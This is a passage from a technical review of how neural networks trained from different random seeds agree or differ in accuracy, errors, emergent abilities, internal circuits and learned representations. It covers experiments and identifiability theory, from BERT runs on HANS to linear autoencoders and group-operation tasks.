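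Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. If the three labels are equally common, this is a kappa of about 0.90. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that includes sentence pairs on which simple rules fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the same words appear will answer that it does. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Performance was reasonably consistent across copies in five of the six main categories of HANS, and nearly every copy failed on some types of sentence. On misleading passives, for example, the best copy was right only 4% of the time.

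*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such differences. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models a run produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the seed.

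D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one known case of such a conflict, a classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had made around lesions they thought were cancerous. If such marks improve predictions on the test data, every well-trained network should use them and fail in the same way when they are missing. Underspecification instead makes failures vary from run to run. The researchers looked for this variation with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check one kind of behaviour, and found it in image classification, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

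Jordan's results are compatible with these findings, because his conclusion covers stable training runs evaluated on ordinary test data. He reports more variation outside those conditions. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings instead of photographs, compared with 0.034 on the standard ImageNet test. Fine-tuning BERT-Large is known to be unstable, and its standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.

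Jordan leaves open why variation grows on unfamiliar data. In HANS, the likely reason is that errors are not independent. A network that ignores word order gets nearly all the swapped sentences wrong, so adding more of them to the test doesn't average out the differences between networks. The 100 copies' accuracy on these sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points. With independent errors and 1,000 sentences, it would be at most 1.2 points. Ordinary test sets probably contain few such sentences, so whether a network uses word order hardly affects its average accuracy.

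McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining were also repeated. To make such studies possible, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They distinguish claims about one trained model, which a larger test set makes more precise, from claims about the training procedure, which also require several seeds.

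Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, accounts for both sources of uncertainty. It draws random samples of the seeds and the test examples, with repeats allowed, and computes the average score. It does this many times, and the spread of the averages shows how uncertain the result is. In a study of gender bias, Sellam and colleagues used the method to measure effects that a single model might not have revealed.

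Variation between seeds can also come from a poor test. Gender-bias scores varied widely between Pythia training runs, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than to real differences in bias.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

On some tasks, most runs either clearly succeed or clearly fail. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed one group with high accuracy and another with low accuracy. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump and conclude that the ability requires a certain size, even though smaller models sometimes learn it.

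Another experiment tested which grammatical rule a network learns when trained to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other only on word order, but the two rules gave different questions for the test sentences. Among 80 six-layer models trained mostly on text that favoured the structural rule, most scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had learned the other rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few applied either rule consistently.

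Zhao and colleagues also tested a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs split into a group that scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, and a group that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split therefore mainly reflected whether a run had learned the format. With the same mixture, all runs of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher. The 80 runs started from mostly the same pretrained weights, so full pretraining from different seeds might not produce the same split.

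The two groups appeared in the loss on the questions as well as in accuracy, so they were not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. The runs did not split this way in training loss. Runs can therefore have similar loss throughout training and still differ in whether they have a particular ability.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for emergent capabilities in the ten-seed Pythia models. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence by predicting the token that followed the first time. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned this. All ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

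These differences are compatible with the stable averages that van der Wal and colleagues found. A benchmark averages over many questions, whereas Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt per task, so their results could partly depend on its wording. They report that tests with several prompts supported the same conclusions, though the times at which abilities appeared varied slightly.

### Circuits behind the behaviour

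Baherwani and colleagues looked for what changed inside the models by comparing the last checkpoint before an ability appeared with the first one after. They recorded the later checkpoint's attention patterns (its scores between pairs of tokens) and inserted them into the earlier checkpoint. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) recovered most of the missing performance. On the repetition task, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that found the token to copy.

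This is evidence that the attention patterns caused the new behaviour, but both checkpoints came from the same run, so the experiment doesn't show whether another seed uses corresponding heads. Baherwani and colleagues found that small transformers trained on an artificial task with known attention patterns learned the parts of the solution in different orders and at different times depending on the seed.

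Other work suggests that the same kinds of circuit do recur. Tigges and colleagues (2024), as cited by Van der Wal and colleagues, found that several circuits appear in Pythia models of different sizes after 2 to 10 billion tokens of training. One of them is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a model with 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. For each attention head C and each token y in a context x, they computed a susceptibility:

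χ = −Cov(ΔL_C, ℓ_xy − L)

The covariance is over small random changes to the weights. ΔL_C is the rise in the overall loss L when only head C's weights change, and ℓ_xy is the loss on this token. A negative value means changes to the head that hurt the model overall tend to hurt this prediction more than average, which suggests the head supports it. The model has 16 heads, so each token gets a list of 16 numbers.

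Wang and colleagues mapped these lists in two dimensions using UMAP, which places similar lists close together. Beginnings of words, ends of words, repeated sequences and spaces occupied different regions of the map. The map's arrangement and its development during training were similar in all four seeds, including the growth of the region associated with the induction circuit.

This is some of the most direct evidence that separately trained language models develop similar large-scale structure. But the comparison is largely visual, and UMAP can distort the overall arrangement. In the seed the paper mainly describes, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation in the susceptibilities. That direction mostly reflects a token's average susceptibility across all the heads, so similar maps needn't mean that individual heads have the same functions. A model this small may also have fewer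 ways to solve its task than a larger one.

Behaviour and internal differences are also linked in the BERT models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped McCoy and colleagues' 100 models by whether they were in the same low-loss region of weight space. These groups were essentially the same as those based on success with the misleading HANS sentences. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, so differences in the order of their units are unlikely to explain the separation.

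A network that fails on these sentences may still encode information about word order without using it in its answer. A probe could detect the information, but only an intervention, such as replacing attention patterns, can test whether the network uses it.

Internal differences also do not always reflect a stable effect of training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a study by Nasermoghadasi (2026) in which 146 sparse-autoencoder features passed a strict significance test, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

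## Theoretical reasons for agreement and disagreement

Experiments with repeated runs measure how much networks agree but rarely explain why. In models simple enough to solve exactly, researchers can work out what the data and the objective determine and what varies by chance. In this section, a feature is a direction or a subspace of a layer unless stated otherwise.

### A linear autoencoder worked by hand

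An autoencoder compresses each input x into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and then rebuilds the input from it. In a linear autoencoder, both steps are matrix multiplications. The encoder W₁ produces the code W₁x, the decoder W₂ turns it into W₂W₁x, and training minimises the average of

‖x − W₂W₁x‖²

Suppose each input has three uncorrelated coordinates with an average of 0 and variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the code can hold only two numbers. The best solution keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third, for an average error of 1. Keeping the first and third would give an average error of 4. One run might learn the code (x₁, x₂). Another might learn (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and recover x₁ by subtracting the second number from the first. For the input (3, 2, 1), the codes are (3, 2) and (5, 2), but both runs rebuild (3, 2, 0).

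The same thing happens with codes of any length, because replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every invertible matrix G. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) describes how the data determine the subspace spanned by the leading principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most, but not a basis for it. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches an optimal solution from any starting point, so the differences between runs don't come from one of them getting stuck. In the example, the two codes have a CCA similarity of 1 but a CKA of only 0.78.

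Weight decay removes part of this freedom. It adds the penalty λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the input and the code are single numbers, every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 rebuilds the input perfectly, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The squares sum to 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, and among all such pairs the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. For x² = 4 and λ = 1, the best weights are both 0.87 or both −0.87. Their product is 0.75, so the rebuilt input is three quarters of the original. If λ is larger than x², both weights shrink to zero and the code carries no information.

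For longer codes, Kunin and colleagues proved that weight decay rules out every transformation except rotations and reflections, which don't change the size of the weights. Two runs on the same data then represent the inputs with the same geometry and have a CKA of 1, but their individual units may not match. The penalty has to apply to the two matrices separately, because G cancels out of the product W₂W₁ and a penalty on the product would therefore allow any invertible G.

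This work began after a 2018 paper by Plaut claimed that one could read the principal directions themselves off a trained linear autoencoder, which the symmetry should prevent. Kunin and colleagues looked at the code and found that it used weight decay, a routine training setting that had determined which property of the representation was reproducible.

A sparsity penalty on the code can restrict the solutions further. Yao and colleagues point out that it leaves only the freedom to reorder the entries and change their signs. For example, rotating the code (3, 2) by 45 degrees preserves its length but reduces the sum of its absolute values from 5 to 4.2, so the penalty is lower for some rotations than for others. In principle, this lets a sparse autoencoder determine individual latents, but the unstable latents that share a subspace show that training doesn't always arrive at the same ones.

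### How starting weights leave a trace

Without weight decay, something other than the data has to select G. Shi and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the matrix

C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

never changes. In the one-number case, C is w₁² − w₂². Suppose one run starts with the weights (1.25, 0.25) and another with (0.25, 1.25). C is 1.5 in the first run and −1.5 in the second. Training has to end at w₁w₂ = 1 with the same C, so the first run ends at (1.41, 0.71) and the second at (0.71, 1.41). They compute the same function, but the first run's code is twice as large.

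CKA ignores a uniform difference in scale like this one. With several units, however, the difference in scale varies by direction. If the runs' starting weights are random and independent, their CKA is below 1 with probability 1, even with more data. Runs on the same data still share the subspace, and an input keeps its k nearest neighbours if the next neighbour is sufficiently farther away than the kth. Weight decay restores agreement on distances, as does tying the weights so that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder.

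Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on linear autoencoders. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs at any sample size, and none of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data, met their thresholds for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, the runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

Practical networks only partly meet the theorem's premises. Many end in a linear layer, so the last hidden layer has the same freedom. But the layers below are nonlinear, and the optimiser takes finite steps, often with momentum (a running average of past gradients). Shi and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear image classifiers with a linear output stage on CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images. They recorded their own predictions before running the experiment.

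With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs trained on 250,000 images agreed on both distances and neighbours, as expected. Without it, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable. They had also expected small starting weights to work about as well as weight decay, but they worked less well. Momentum changed C during training and contributed about five times as much disagreement over distances as training close to gradient flow did. The mechanism therefore operates in these networks, but the theorem doesn't predict how much they will agree.

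### Equal outputs and identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution of outputs. Ordinary networks are not identifiable in this sense because of permutation symmetry. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) therefore used a weaker requirement and asked when two networks with equal outputs must have representations that are equal up to an invertible linear map.

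Their theorem covers networks that assign probabilities to labels by

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the last layer before the output, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is the list of output weights for label y. The sum runs over all labels y′. Ordinary classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

The proof is short:

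1. Suppose two networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give every label the same probability for every input. Divide the probability of one label, A, by that of another, B. The sums cancel.
2. Taking logarithms gives (g(A) − g(B)) · f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B)) · f′(x).
3. Choose M pairs of labels for which these differences are linearly independent in each network. Put the differences into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
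4. Both matrices are invertible, so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input.

Suppose one network has the output weights (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "car", and represents a certain image as (3, 1). Its log-odds are 3 for cat over car and 1 for dog over car. A second network uses the weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0) for the same classes. To give the same probabilities, its two activations must add up to 3 and the first must exceed the second by 1, so it must represent the image as (2, 1). The same linear rule converts the first network's representation of every other image into the second's.

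The theorem by Roeder and colleagues concerns agreement between subspaces. According to Yao and colleagues, an invertible linear map preserves subspaces, their dimensions and whatever a linear probe can read, but not angles or lengths. Equal outputs therefore don't imply that two concepts lie at the same angle in both networks, or that any unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that identifiability theory usually relates a learned representation to the true variables behind the data. Roeder and colleagues instead relate two learned representations to each other, so two runs could satisfy their theorem without either recovering the true variables.

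Step 3 requires at least M + 1 labels, a requirement known as the diversity condition. GPT-2 can easily meet it because it has about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand units in its last layer. A CIFAR-10 classifier with hundreds of units in its last layer has only ten labels, so equal outputs fix at most nine combinations of those units and leave the rest undetermined. The theorem also applies only to the last layer and assumes exactly equal outputs, which independently trained networks almost never have.

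Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks follow the theorem. They trained networks on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to match the top of an image to its bottom half, and found that the last layers of separate runs were more linearly related when the networks were wider or trained on more data. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were more closely related across models than three earlier layers were. This result fits the theorem but doesn't strictly test it, because the theorem requires last layers of equal width and the four models' widths differ.

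### Nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two runs with almost equal outputs can have representations that are far from equivalent. They measured the closeness of outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs, because minimising the usual training loss for classifiers and language models amounts to minimising this divergence from the true distribution.

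A case with four labels shows how the proof works. The last layer has two units, and each network maps all images of a class to one of four evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. In the first network, the order around the circle is cat, dog, car, truck. In the second, dog and car swap places. Each label's output weights form a vector of length ρ that points towards its class. In both networks, a cat image then scores ρ for "cat", 0 for the two neighbouring classes and −ρ for the opposite one.

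For ρ = 3, both networks give "cat" a probability of about 0.91, but they divide the rest differently. For ρ = 10, the probability is 0.9999, which leaves almost nothing to divide. As ρ grows, the KL divergence approaches zero while the points on the circle stay where they are. Yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Car is the exact negative of cat in the first network, and a linear map would preserve that, but car is at a right angle to cat in the second.

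When Nielsen and colleagues built such pairs and increased ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average CCA correlation never rose above about 0.001.

They also found reordered classes in trained networks. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-unit last layers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. The average CCA correlation between them was 0.55. Training can therefore produce the rearrangement, but this pair doesn't illustrate the theorem, because the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1. A two-unit layer also forces ten classes into an unusually tight space. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations.

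The reordered networks do differ greatly in their logits, the scores before conversion into probabilities. For a cat image, "dog" scores ρ more than "car" in the first network and ρ less in the second. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that if two networks' logits are close on average, their last layers must be close to linearly related. The KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no label's probability ever falls below some floor τ:

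(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 then allows a squared logit distance of more than 23,000, so the bound doesn't usefully constrain the representations.

This result matters when one network (the student) trains to imitate another (the teacher). In experiments on artificial data and images, students that matched the teacher's logits kept more of the teacher's linear structure than students that minimised the KL divergence. For independent runs, the result means that low loss on the same task doesn't by itself imply shared subspaces. Where researchers find shared subspaces, something else about training must have helped to produce them.

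### Two objectives with the same order of distances

Different training objectives can also produce different representations. Shi and colleagues studied two contrastive learners, which train on pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and learn to place them closer together than unrelated inputs. One minimised InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, and the other minimised a spectral contrastive loss.

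In their model, both learners recover the same underlying relation between inputs as the data grow, but they convert it into distances differently. If D is the squared distance between two inputs for the InfoNCE learner, the spectral learner's squared distance approaches

2(1 − exp(−D / 2t))

where t is a constant called the temperature. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order stays the same, but the largest is now only 2.2 times the smallest instead of four times. The two learners therefore come to agree on neighbours and on the order of all distances, while their CKA stays below 1. Two learners with the same objective come to agree on distances as well.

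The premises are strict, requiring that the set of possible inputs is finite, that related pairs follow a particular formula, and that each learner finds the exact minimum of its loss. Even then, agreement can take a great deal of data. None of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the exact order of all the distances among eight inputs when trained on 268 million examples, while 94 agreed when trained on 17 billion.

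The prediction failed for networks trained on CIFAR-5m. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral runs disagreed even on nearest neighbours. The networks also differed by more than a distortion of distances. Shi and colleagues looked for an increasing function that would convert one network's distances into the other's, but the best one removed a median of only 15% of the difference that remained after a simple rescaling and shift, compared with 100% when they applied the theorem's own formula.

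### Data with several sufficient patterns

The autoencoder's runs differ only in how they describe the same subspace. In other networks, runs may also differ in which input patterns they detect, and here "feature" means such a pattern. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) use differences of this kind to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble, improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in their seed and are about equally accurate.

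Their answer is that many classes have several patterns, or views, each of which is enough to recognise the class. A car, for example, has headlights, wheels and windows. Most photographs show all of them, but some show only one. A network's random initial weights make it respond slightly more to one of these patterns, and training strengthens that response. Once the network classifies most of the training images correctly, those images contribute little to the gradient, so the network learns little about the other patterns. It fits the remaining images by memorising them.

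Suppose each class has two patterns, either of which is enough to identify it. Of the test images, 80% show both patterns, 10% show only the first, and 10% show only the second. A network that has learned one pattern per class gets the 80% right and half of the rest, so its accuracy is 90%. A second network may have learned the other pattern for about half of the classes. It also scores 90%, but on 10% of the images one network is right and the other is wrong. Among ten networks, the chance that all have learned the same pattern for a given class is 1 in 512, so the ensemble can recognise nearly every image. A single network trained to copy the ensemble's probabilities can also learn patterns it would otherwise have missed.

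This account fits Jordan's finding that repeated runs have nearly the same accuracy but make almost independent errors on different images. However, the proof is for a shallow network and artificial data with several patterns built into each class, so it doesn't establish that natural classes divide so neatly. Networks that Nakkiran trained from different seeds shared many of the patterns that adversarial examples exploit, so real networks probably learn more than one pattern per class and differ only in some of them.

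### Simple solutions and hard tasks

Huh and colleagues used two arguments to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The first is that fewer solutions work when a task is harder or when a network must do more tasks at once. For example, there are 16 rules for turning the answers to two yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. Learning a rule's output for one of the four combinations of answers halves the number of rules that fit, so two remain after three combinations and one remains after all four. Similarly, a network that has to predict many things about the world should have fewer solutions available than one that only separates cats from dogs.

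The second argument is based on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions even when complicated ones fit the data equally well. If two rules fit the data and training leads both networks to the simpler one, the networks will agree without further data. The linear explanation of adversarial transfer relies on a bias of this kind, and Hacohen and colleagues' finding that networks learn the same examples first is consistent with simplicity bias.

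Both arguments apply most directly to the function that a network computes, which does not always determine its representation. The linear autoencoder's task, for example, has a single best function but infinitely many codes that achieve it. More data or more tasks would not determine the code if the same freedom remained. A preference for small weights does determine it, up to rotation, so simplicity can help if it applies to the weights as well as the function.

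A preference for simplicity also doesn't favor one pattern over another when both are equally simple, as headlights and wheels might be. Even when one rule looks simpler, training runs don't always agree. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models could rely on shared words or take account of word order, and the balance between the two varied from run to run. The two arguments are reasons to expect more agreement from larger models on broader tasks, but they don't establish how much more, or at what level.

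### A test with group operations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested universality on tasks whose possible features can be listed mathematically. Small networks received two elements of a group and had to output the result of combining them. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and can always be undone. For example, the ways of shuffling five cards form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

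Adding hours on a clock is a simple example. A network could represent each hour as a rotation of 30 degrees. To add 5 and 9, it combines rotations of 150 and 270 degrees to get 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the rotation for 2. But 150 degrees per hour works too. After removing full turns, the rotations for 5 and 9 are then 30 and 270 degrees, and their sum, 300 degrees, is the rotation for 2. For other groups, matrices take the place of these rotations. Representation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such matrices, lists the basic sets of matrices for each finite group.

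Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of universality. In the strong version, separate networks learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, they follow the same general principles and use features from the same family, but the particular features and circuits vary. The researchers examined the networks' weights and outputs and concluded that all of the networks used an algorithm based on sets of matrices. Which sets a network learned, and in what order, varied between runs. The results support weak universality and count against the strong version.

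The runs differed even when their features were compared as mathematical functions of the input, which is a less strict test than matching single units. The comparison is weakest in how it identifies the algorithm. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained to combine permutations of five and six objects, and described a different algorithm, based on the group's subgroups. If they are right, the shared family is not the one that Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

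Researchers don't have a complete list of the features a practical network could learn, so they can't easily tell whether two different features belong to one family. The group tasks also have many equally good solutions, so the seed has more influence than it might on a task with one clearly best solution.
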